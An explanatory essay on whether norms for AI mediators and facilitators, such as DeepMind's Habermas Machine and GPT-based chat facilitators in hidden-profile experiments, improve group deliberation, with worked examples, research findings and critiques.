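# Can conversational norms for AI systems improve group deliberation?

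## What is group deliberation, and what would count as improving it?

Group deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before they form a judgement or make a decision. Juries deliberate, as do hiring panels, hospital teams, parliaments and the assemblies of ordinary citizens that governments sometimes convene on difficult questions. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, call this "talk-centric" as opposed to "vote-centric" decision-making. Participants listen, justify what they want and stay willing to change their minds, rather than only adding up the preferences they arrived with.

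Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have begun to take part in such discussions. They summarise long debates, draft statements for divided groups, encourage quiet members to speak and sometimes argue for one side. A conversational norm is a rule for how an AI behaves in a discussion, such as when it speaks, whom it addresses and whether it gives its own view.

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define deliberation. *Deliberative Democracy and Political Decision-Making*, by Green, Kingzette and Neblo, uses a broad definition, the exchange of politically relevant justifications, which includes informal conversations between ordinary citizens. Mercier and Landemore's *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012) uses a stricter one, under which people deliberate only to the extent that they use reasoning to gather and evaluate arguments for and against a proposition. By that standard,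 a group can talk politely without deliberating. Two actors who recite the transcript of a debate are not deliberating, and neither is a listener who treats the other side's argument only as a prompt for a reply.

Practitioners tend to work from a checklist. The Scottish Government's *D is for deliberation* (2024) takes its list from the scholar Oliver Escobar: seeking evidence, evaluating alternatives, giving and taking public reasons, re-examining preferences, seeking agreement, and reaching an informed decision. The same page recommends a trained facilitator. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues looked up 316 American facilitators on a booking site for *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026) and found that the middle half charged $1,500 to $3,000 a day. Few committees can afford that, and an AI costs much less.

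### What an AI might do in a discussion

Imagine four tenants choosing a roofing firm in a group chat. Ruth writes that Northside is the cheapest. Omar agrees and adds that it can start in May. Jo asks whether that settles it. Piotr once hired Northside, and the firm left the job half finished, but he has written nothing.

An AI in the chat could recap that the group has two points in favour of Northside, price and start date, and nothing yet on the other firm. It could question Piotr about whether he has dealt with either company. It could dissent, arguing that the cheapest quote often leaves out the scaffolding and that the other firm is the safer choice. Or it could stay silent, in which case the tenants probably hire Northside within the minute. The same model can do any of these, and a norm such as "speak only when someone addresses you" or "before a decision, invite anyone who has not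 yet written" determines which it does. Alsobay and colleagues note that designers who move an AI into a live group chat have to decide when it speaks and to whom, as well as what it says.

Facilitation research separates process interventions from content interventions. A process intervention shapes how the group talks (turns, time, recaps, reminders) without adding a view on the question. A content intervention adds an argument, a fact or a recommendation. Asking Piotr to speak is a process intervention, while the warning about scaffolding is a content intervention. The warning would still be one if it were phrased as a question, because asking "Has anyone checked whether the quote includes scaffolding?" has the effect of an argument. Even the recap slightly steers the group toward the other firm by mentioning that nobody has discussed it.

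AI systems play several roles in groups, and different norms suit each one. A mediator collects members' views and drafts statements meant to express common ground. A summariser condenses what people have said without drafting a compromise. A facilitator manages a live discussion but does not take part in the decision. An AI participant contributes arguments or opinions as a member of the group, sometimes as a devil's advocate assigned to argue against the view the group is settling on. A private helper works with one person out of the others' sight. For example, the chatbot in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) questions people about their own views before they meet.

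### Why groups fail without help

A hidden profile task is a group exercise in which members can find the best option only by sharing facts that they hold separately. For example, suppose three people are choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all the facts carry equal weight. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each also knows two facts for A that the others don't. So each person starts with three facts for A and four for B, and leans towards B. If they told one another everything, they would count seven against four and choose A.

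The example comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which introduced the design. Students met in groups of four to pick the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. When the experimenters divided the same facts among the members so that each saw only two of A's good points, 18% of the groups chose A, even though the instructions had told students that other members might have different information.

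Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each member of a four-person group has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one member then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, even if nobody prefers familiar facts. Members' existing preferences add to the imbalance. Stasser and Titus argue that people mostly recall, and choose to mention, what supports the option they already like. After the discussions in which each member had started with only some of the facts, members remembered more good points about the winner than before, and most members had read those points at the outset.

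Groups spend most of their time on what everyone knew beforehand, and those facts also have more influence on the result. Psychologists call this the common-knowledge effect. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) tested whether a fact influences a group's judgement more when more members knew it before they met, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that it does. Discussing shared facts may do little harm in itself. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that the quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information came up. On that evidence, an AI that recaps what is already in the chat helps less than one that gets Piotr to share what the others don't know.

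Facts also stay hidden because the people who know them say little. Alsobay and colleagues point to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and communication apprehension, a reluctance to speak that can especially discourage people from raising unusual or dissenting points. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, observe that unlimited commenting lets a few people crowd out everyone else in online discussions, and that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers.

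Groups also agree too early. In 47 of the 56 groups that Stasser and Titus ran, one candidate had more supporters than any other before discussion began, and that candidate won in 43 of them. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so in one version they split the early support between the two weaker candidates. Those groups did no better, so disagreement between two wrong answers apparently doesn't help a group find the right one. The seven groups that chose the best candidate, A, from scattered facts all happened to include at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

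*Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect* (Myers, 2018) reviews later work in which dissent looks more useful. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups in which at least one member preferred a different job candidate spent more time on unshared facts and made better decisions. Myers also doubts that the common-knowledge effect carries over to politics, since nearly all the experiments give members a single common goal. In two experiments where members' interests partly conflicted, Myers found no sign that a fact counted for less when only one person knew it. These results are a reason for caution about how widely the common-knowledge effect applies, but they don't refute it, since one of the experiments had only 39 groups across three conditions and could have missed a modest effect.

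### When arguing together works

Other evidence suggests that people reason better when they argue with others than when they think alone. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) say that reasoning evolved for arguing, which involves producing reasons that persuade others and checking the reasons they give in return. People reasoning alone mostly collect support for what they already think, while in a group other people raise objections.

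Mercier and Sperber's most striking case is a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is E and 7. Many people pick the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is behind it. Working alone, about 10% of people solve puzzles of this type, and the figure reaches 80% in the group experiments that Mercier and Sperber cite.

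Mercier and Sperber argue that the others don't just defer to whoever seems cleverest. In the transcripts, most participants change their minds only after someone has thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. On some problems, no member starts with the solution, and the group reaches it by combining the correct parts of several half-right answers.

Groups are good at card puzzles and bad at choosing a student president, and two differences between the tasks may explain why. The first is that the puzzle has a demonstrable answer, while nobody can prove that one candidate is better than another. Mercier and Sperber limit their claim that "truth wins" to problems with a demonstrable answer, and concede that results on other kinds of group task are very mixed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Myers lists the common-knowledge effect as robust to whether the task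 has a clear correct answer. The location of the evidence probably matters at least as much. In the card puzzle, everyone can see all the information they need, and once someone has voiced a good argument the rest can inspect it. In a hidden profile, different members hold the decisive facts, and skill at evaluating arguments doesn't help with a fact that nobody has mentioned.

Arguing also requires someone who disagrees. When all the members of a group agree at the outset, each adds reasons for the shared view, nobody challenges them, and the members come to hold the view more firmly. An AI that dissents might help such a group but hinder one that is already arguing well.

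### Four kinds of result

Mercier and Landemore list standards that researchers have applied to deliberation, including greater respect between participants, consensus, more coherent beliefs and the substantive quality of the outcome. A discussion can do well on one standard and badly on another, so it helps to assess separately what the group decided, what members came to believe, how the discussion went and how members felt about it.

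Agreement is a bad proxy for any of these, because a group can agree on a mistake. In the groups that Stasser and Titus had biased towards candidate B, individual support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it, while support for the better candidate fell from 25% to 20%. Anyone measuring only convergence would have counted this as an improvement. Steenbergen and colleagues treat consensus as a goal that participants should pursue but need not reach.

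Judging a group's decision requires some independent idea of the right answer. The hidden profile task is useful because its designer sets that answer in advance, though it is right only in the sense that the members' pooled facts favour it. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no such answer to check against. Mercier and Landemore doubt that anyone will ever know for certain whether the 2008 bank bailouts were the best response to the crisis, but they maintain that such questions have better and worse answers.

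The best-known instrument for measuring how deliberation changes opinions is the Deliberative Poll, which James Fishkin devised in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material, bring them together for a weekend of small moderated groups and sessions with competing experts, and then ask the original questions again. Organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. In a 2007 poll in Sofia, agreement that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease" rose from 60% to 69%. These percentages don't show whether opinion improved, and a before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing papers and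 the experts.

Much research looks at what deliberation produces and little at what groups do while deliberating, according to *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, which sets out a coding scheme for face-to-face and online groups. The most common tool for measuring the discussion itself is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen and colleagues derived from Jürgen Habermas's theory of how people should argue about norms. Coders take each speech that makes a demand (a proposal about what the group should or should not decide) and score it on seven dimensions.

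| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: someone interrupts the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeal to a group's interests | 2: appeal to the common good |
| Respect toward groups | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
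| Respect toward demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: speaker ignores them | 3: speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: speaker sits on a position | 2: mediating proposal that fits the agenda |

Two coders who used the index to score a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues agreed on 461 of 504 judgements. All 56 speeches got a zero for constructive politics. For online chat, Li and colleagues replace participation with a score for conversational engagement. A speech that only asks a clarifying question gets no score because it makes no demand, although a question is what the four tenants most needed. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have not settled on a threshold for high or low deliberative quality, which makes the index better for comparing discussions than for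 passing or failing one.

Questionnaires measure members' impressions, such as satisfaction, trust in the facilitator and perceived inclusion, which is how far members feel heard rather than how much they spoke or influenced the group. These impressions matter because people who feel ignored may stop coming, but they are weak evidence of good reasoning. Enríquez and colleagues warn that users may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement, so a group may like its AI because it never challenged them.

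Experiments on any of these outcomes rely on random assignment, in which chance decides which groups get the AI. A later difference between the groups is then unlikely to come from who was in them. Researchers often report the size of this difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). If groups with an AI average 11 points, groups without one average 10, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

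## Can an AI write a statement that a divided group will endorse?

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree find common ground. It collects each member's opinion privately, drafts a group statement, and revises it after members criticise it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Habermas, who in their reading thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

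The procedure copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party separately and then proposes something all of them might accept. Members communicate only with the mediator, not with one another.

### How the machine works

Suppose five residents are considering whether their town should close its high street to cars. Each has five minutes to write a private paragraph giving a position and some reasons. People in the experiments wrote 65 words on average. A large language model then uses the question and all five paragraphs to write 16 candidate statements. The model is a version of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla that DeepMind trained further on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

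A second, smaller model, the reward model, predicts how much each resident will agree with each candidate statement, based on that resident's own paragraph. DeepMind trained it on pairs of statements that earlier participants had ranked. If it scores one statement a point higher than another for Ana, the predicted chance that she prefers the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The machine turns each resident's predicted scores into a ranking, then runs a simulated election with the five rankings as votes.

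The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. Imagine that the machine had written only three statements and predicted these rankings:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close it every day | Close it at weekends | Keep it open |
| Ben | Close it every day | Close it at weekends | Keep it open |
| Carl | Keep it open | Close it at weekends | Close it every day |
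| Dina | Keep it open | Close it at weekends | Close it every day |
| Eve | Close it at weekends | Close it every day | Keep it open |

A count of first choices would give a tie between closing the street every day and keeping it open. Head to head, weekend closure beats daily closure by three votes to two (Carl, Dina and Eve) and beats keeping the street open by three to two (Ana, Ben and Eve), so it wins even though only Eve puts it first. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the Schulze method then ignores the narrowest majority. The method also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16.

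The machine repeats this process to produce several statements, which the residents rate and rank. A second election, with real votes, picks the winner. Each resident then writes a private critique of it. Ana might object that weekend closure does nothing about weekday traffic outside the school. The machine drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the residents rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The cycle takes about 15 minutes.

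### The 2022 predecessor

An earlier version had no critiques and no vote. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a social welfare function, a formula that combines individual scores into one score for the group:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted agreement scores, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score. Suppose five members' predicted scores are 7, 7, 6, 6 and 1 for one statement and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first statement has a higher average (5.4 against 4.8), but its lowest score is 1, compared with 4 for the second.

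A vote would also choose the first statement, by four to one, and the fifth member's strong dislike would count for no more than a mild preference. Tessler and a new group of co-authors defend the change to voting in a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). Averaging scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. The choice may matter less in practice, since Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement when they compared several versions of the formula.

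About 800 British participants, in groups of four or five, compared the system with simpler versions. They preferred its statements to those of the same language model without the extra training in more than 70% of comparisons. On 41% of the questions that had split a group, the system produced at least one statement that every member agreed with to some degree. Participants also preferred the best AI statement to the best-liked opinion from another member 65% of the time, but this was an easy test because members wrote those opinions to express their own views, not to win over the group.

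### What groups endorsed

For a harder test in the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus for every statement that the group liked best, worth up to about half their base pay. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

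The machine had a modest lead over amateur mediators. A professional mediator would ask follow-up questions and find out which demands each side could give up, while these mediators wrote a single statement for each question. The experiment also left out the critique phase, so it compared first drafts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the mediators were not professionals, and say the machine's main promise is speed, fairness and scale rather than superhuman mediation. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while a person took several minutes.

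The machine's statements were also longer than the human ones (126 words against 105), and people tended to like longer statements. But the machine's statements still received more endorsement after adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no difference between the machine and human statements in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority.

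Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of experiments with 1,692 people in total, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into the revision. To test this, Tessler and colleagues asked another 245 people to write critiques, then showed them some statements from a machine that had received the critiques and some from a machine that had not. Groups ranked the statements informed by critiques higher. This is the study's best evidence for a single conversational norm, because everyone had put in the same effort and only the machine's access to the critiques varied.

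Other studies of AI-drafted consensus lack that check. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), for example, three widely used language models drafted proposals on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Participants eventually accepted the proposals, in some cases only after four or five rounds. They may have done so because the text had improved or because they were tired of objecting.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* suggests that communicators borrow the procedure: private opinions, AI drafts, a group ranking, critiques and a second ranking. Its six steps leave out the predicted rankings and the simulated election, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* credits with most of the gain in endorsement. An organisation that follows the advice with an ordinary chatbot is therefore using a different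 system from the one DeepMind tested. A current chatbot may well draft better than Chinchilla, a model from 2022, but that doesn't mean it can predict what each member will accept. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, did worse at this than the small reward model when DeepMind gave it instructions but no special training.

### What members came to believe

People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues also asked members before and after each session how much they agreed with a position on the question. They measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group split three to two scores 20 points, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

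Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In the first set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not moved in 60%.

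For comparison, 372 other people rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues describe this as an unmediated exchange of views, but participants could not reply to one another. The comparison therefore shows that the machine did more to bring people together than reading others' opinions did, but not how it compares with an ordinary conversation.

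Working towards a shared text may bring people together whether an AI or a human writes it. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's.

Agreement could also rise because a mediator ignores dissenters. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, and placed every opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". With the majority's opinions set at 0 on that line and the minority's at 1, the first statements were at 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group (29%). After the critiques, the revised statements were at 0.36. Dissenters apparently used their critiques to move the text towards their side.

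Although dissenters gained ground in the wording, members' opinions moved more often towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%. The placement of texts on the line is rough, since an opinion's position had a correlation of only 0.64 with its writer's own rating.

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a more representative test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement rose again.

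All the groups in this virtual assembly considered the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Every group used the machine, so these shifts could also have come from writing about the question or from thinking about it for longer.

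### The norms built into the machine

The machine's main norm is to seek the widest endorsement. A candidate statement succeeds if the reward model predicts that members will rank it highly, and no step checks whether it is true.

Another norm is not to persuade. Bakker and colleagues say they did not train their model to hold an opinion or to persuade people of one. But a mediator that avoids taking sides can still add ideas. In a sample discussion of compulsory voting published by Tessler and colleagues, the winning statement included a proposal that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. This was a content intervention, and probably a useful one, since inventing a compromise is part of a mediator's job.

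Tessler and colleagues also tested whether slanted statements had shifted opinion in the virtual assembly. They found no significant link between the side that a group's statements favoured and the direction in which its members moved. However, the estimate was in the direction of a link and too imprecise to rule out a small one. Recaps by an apparently neutral AI raise the same worry that they could steer a group's opinions.

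The machine also follows the norm of answering critiques, which has the strongest experimental support. Most criticism of the machine concerns a fourth norm, dealing with each member separately.

### Is it deliberation if nobody talks?

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. Sætra thinks that friction between opponents helps people understand the values behind a disagreement. The experiments did not measure whether members came to trust, respect or understand one another. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that members only write twice and evaluate statements twice, and never have to defend a position to someone who rejects it.

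Tessler and colleagues concede that their procedure loses body language and the chance to build relationships. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* replies that people may be more candid when nobody can judge them, and that the loss matters more for some purposes than others. Two communities in conflict need to trust each other, whereas a committee may only need to agree on the text of a document. In surveys, participants said they usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. This is good evidence that they felt included, but it doesn't show how members regarded one another, which was Sætra's question.

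The Habermas Machine's procedure has a further drawback if Mercier and Sperber are right that people reason better when others attack their arguments. Members criticise the group's statement, but they don't criticise one another's arguments. Carl can keep a bad argument for leaving the high street open throughout, because Ana never learns that he made it. An experiment comparing the machine with a live, moderated discussion would show how much this matters, but DeepMind's experiments did not make that comparison.

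Some designers would cut human involvement further. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies people's limited attention as the remaining bottleneck, since participants must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives write and rank candidate statements on people's behalf. This saves time, but people lose the private reflection that the Habermas Machine still requires.

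Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine misrepresents Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people must be open to agreement to argue in good faith, but they need not reach it, and he calls consensus "unattainable". The machine always ends with a group statement, so a discussion cannot end with the discovery that two positions are irreconcilable. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* raises related doubts about the kind of agreement an artificial consensus generator produces.

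Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They say that a statement can report a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that designers could prompt the same system to highlight disagreement instead. For the high street, the system might report that everyone accepts some weekend closure but that people disagree about weekdays. A council might find that more useful than a compromise. But the designers would have to ask participants whether the statement describes their disagreement accurately, rather than whether they agree with it.

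Two of Palomo Hernández's other criticisms are weaker. One is that the machine treats fairness as maximising the group's average satisfaction, but this describes the 2022 system better than the 2024 one, which uses ranked votes. The other is that a language model generated the discussion questions and researchers removed those they thought too provocative, but Palomo Hernández accepts that a group could use the machine on questions it had chosen itself.

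### Endorsement is not truth

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine cannot check facts and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They say other democratic procedures share this weakness, and they recommend using the machine within a larger process. Citizens' assemblies, for example, hear from experts before they deliberate.

Even when a member knows the decisive fact, the machine's selection method could keep it out of the chosen statement. If a mediator privately asked the four tenants for their opinions on the roofing firms, Piotr might well mention that Northside once left a job half finished. That would be an improvement on the group chat, where he wrote nothing. But the reward model predicts each tenant's reaction from what that tenant has already written, and the other three have written in favour of Northside. A candidate statement built around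 Piotr's warning would probably score badly with all three and lose the simulated election, even though seeing the warning might have changed their minds. DeepMind tested the machine on political and social questions with no agreed answer, so its experiments cannot show how often this would happen.

People may also endorse a statement because they trust its source. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had written the group statements. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worry that participants saw the system as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Sætra likewise warns that people who consider a machine neutral may examine its statements less critically, and calls for research into whether people judge the same statement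 differently when they think a human wrote it. This would be easy to test, since only the label has to change.

Outside an experiment, distrust may be the bigger problem. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation when an AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, even a statement that everyone present endorses will leave out their views. Those who do attend may also be less sincere when the result counts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that the machine's design assumes sincere opinions, and that participants might learn with experience to misstate theirs to get a result they prefer.

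### Can a statement win by being vague?

In the high street example, the statement "The council should balance the needs of shoppers, residents and drivers" could replace weekend closure. If all five residents ranked it where they ranked weekend closure, it would win by the same votes but settle nothing. In *Computing consensus*, a study mainly of the opinion-mapping platform Polis, Connor (2026) argues that deliberation with language models risks "illusions of consensus", in which generic statements make people appear to agree.

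The best evidence that the system was not just producing platitudes comes from a test in the 2022 study. Bakker and colleagues secretly left out one or two members' opinions when generating some of the statements. The excluded members agreed with these statements less than everyone else did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although they rated the quality of the writing about the same. Platitudes would have appealed equally to both groups, so the statements did depend on what particular people had written. Half a point is a small difference, though, and much of the statements' appeal may still have been general.

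A statement can also be specific and still leave out what a dissenter asked for. Bakker and colleagues give a randomly chosen example about whether to lower speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits, citing pollution, fuel use and road deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted to reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. A third was mostly content. The AI wrote that current limits were appropriate, and called for stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of fast driving on fuel efficiency and pollution. It used some of the first participant's reasons to support education, but included neither participant's request for lower limits.

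Vagueness probably gets worse as groups grow, because a statement has to satisfy more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* concedes that maximising endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a control for this, in which a model writes a bridging statement from the topic alone. If a group likes that statement as much as one based on its members' opinions, its endorsement is very weak evidence of what they think.

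Another solution is to write a separate statement for each group of like-minded people instead of one that suits everybody. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) has a language model do this, with instructions to take "a single, clear stance" and not to list several viewpoints. The five residents might then get one statement in favour of closing the high street and one in favour of keeping it open. Both would be specific enough to argue about, but the residents would still have to choose between them.

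## Do groups decide better when an AI prompts quiet members and tracks the discussion?

The Habermas Machine keeps members apart, but an AI facilitator joins their live conversation, where it can invite a silent member to speak or list what the group has covered. Two experiments from 2026 tested such facilitators on hidden profile tasks. Both teams preregistered their studies, recording their plans in advance, but got different results. In one experiment, the AI drew out more facts, but groups did not make better choices. In the other, the share of groups that agreed on the right choice rose from about a third to more than half.

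### A message every 90 seconds

Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host an international sporting event. Ten facts described each city. The scores below count each good fact as +1, each bad one as −1 and each neutral one as 0. Group members used colours as names.

| City | All the facts | Blue's sheet | Green's sheet | Orange's sheet | Pink's sheet | Red's sheet |
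|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldoron | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Myloria | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cragnio | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Eldoron was the best city by a wide margin, but every member started out preferring Myloria, so a vote without discussion would probably have been unanimous for Myloria. All five members knew Eldoron's one drawback, above-average humidity, but five of its seven advantages, such as easy public transport, each appeared on only one member's sheet. No member saw more than one of Myloria's three drawbacks.

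Groups had ten minutes in a text chat. Some had no help, and some saw one opening message saying that members might have different information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both kinds of facilitator were told to make sure everyone was heard and to tally the pros and cons, but neither received any facts about the cities. The software prompted GPT-4o every 90 seconds, whatever was happening in the chat, and also whenever a member tagged it.

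Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, a moderate to large effect (d = 0.61). They also mentioned more than the groups with a human facilitator or the opening message, and they did so without writing more messages. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with the AI, compared with 39% of groups without help. The most productive member added no more facts with the AI than without it, so the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

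But 23% of the groups with the AI chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that saw the opening message. These differences could easily be due to chance. Comparing the 70 AI groups with the 70 unaided groups gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect of 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

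One reason is that the extra facts barely changed which city the evidence favoured. If each group had added up the facts its members mentioned, 63% of the groups with the AI and 60% of the unaided groups would have chosen Eldoron. The larger problem is that many groups didn't choose the city with the highest total. At least 40% of the groups with the AI had mentioned enough facts to put Eldoron ahead but still picked another city. Across all the groups, the final choice was much more closely related to what members had said about Myloria, their original favourite, than to what they had said about Eldoron. This is only a correlation, but it fits the older finding that people give more weight to evidence for an option they already like.

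Some of these choices may have been reasonable. Groups were asked for "reasonable criteria" and never told that every fact counted equally, so they could sensibly decide that nightlife matters more than a pleasant breeze. Alsobay and colleagues judge the choices by the totals, and cite a review of 24 hidden profile studies in which groups were much more likely to find the intended answer when every member had all the facts. Their own experiment didn't include such a condition, so nobody knows how many groups would have picked Eldoron with all the facts. If the figure were 50%, a facilitator would have had far less room to improve the results than the table suggests.

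Members generally rated their own success and the discussion's productivity highly, with no clear difference between conditions. They rated the AI above the human facilitators for drawing out and summarising information, but found it more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators, and some people said they felt rushed. Such a facilitator might well have got Piotr to tell the other tenants about Northside's unfinished job, but they might still have hired Northside.

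### A message only when it seems needed

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose a new professor from three candidates. Each candidate had ten ratings of average, good or exceptional, for things like publications and teaching. Each member saw four ratings per candidate that the whole group shared, plus two that nobody else had. Participants were told that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each, but the ratings each member saw favoured a different candidate.

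A third of the groups had no facilitator. Another third shared one AI, which posted in the group chat. In the remaining groups, each member had a separate AI assistant whose messages nobody else could see. Both versions ran on GPT-5 and followed the same procedure:

1. Every ten seconds, the software checks whether anyone has posted in the chat.
2. If so, the model reads the conversation and scores three possible messages from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. They are a summary, a nudge to someone who has said little, and a devil's advocate message.
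3. If the highest score is 70 or below, the AI stays silent.
4. If the highest score is above 70, the model writes that kind of message, in fewer than 75 words.
5. If someone posts while the model is working, the software discards the draft and starts again with the latest conversation. Otherwise it sends the message.

The prompt lists cues for each score. A summary scores higher when people repeat themselves or discuss several subjects at once, a nudge when someone hasn't spoken in the last eight to ten lines, and a devil's advocate message when everyone agrees quickly without objections. A recent message of the same kind lowers the score. Suppose all three members settle on B within two minutes. The model might give a summary 40, a nudge 55 and a devil's advocate message 85, and then write that the group seems to favour B but that A is exceptional in citations. It would have written nothing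 if the top score had been 65.

Córdova and colleagues describe the facilitator as supporting the process without deciding for the group. However, a devil's advocate message contributes to the content of the discussion, because it gives reasons for a rival candidate. The model couldn't deliberately argue for the right candidate, since it had only the ratings that members mentioned in the chat. But it did have a list of which members had ratings for which criteria. In the public version, the prompt stated that only one member had the ratings for mentorship and teaching. The model was instructed not to reveal this, but it could still direct a question about teaching to that member. The facilitator in the city experiment had no such list.

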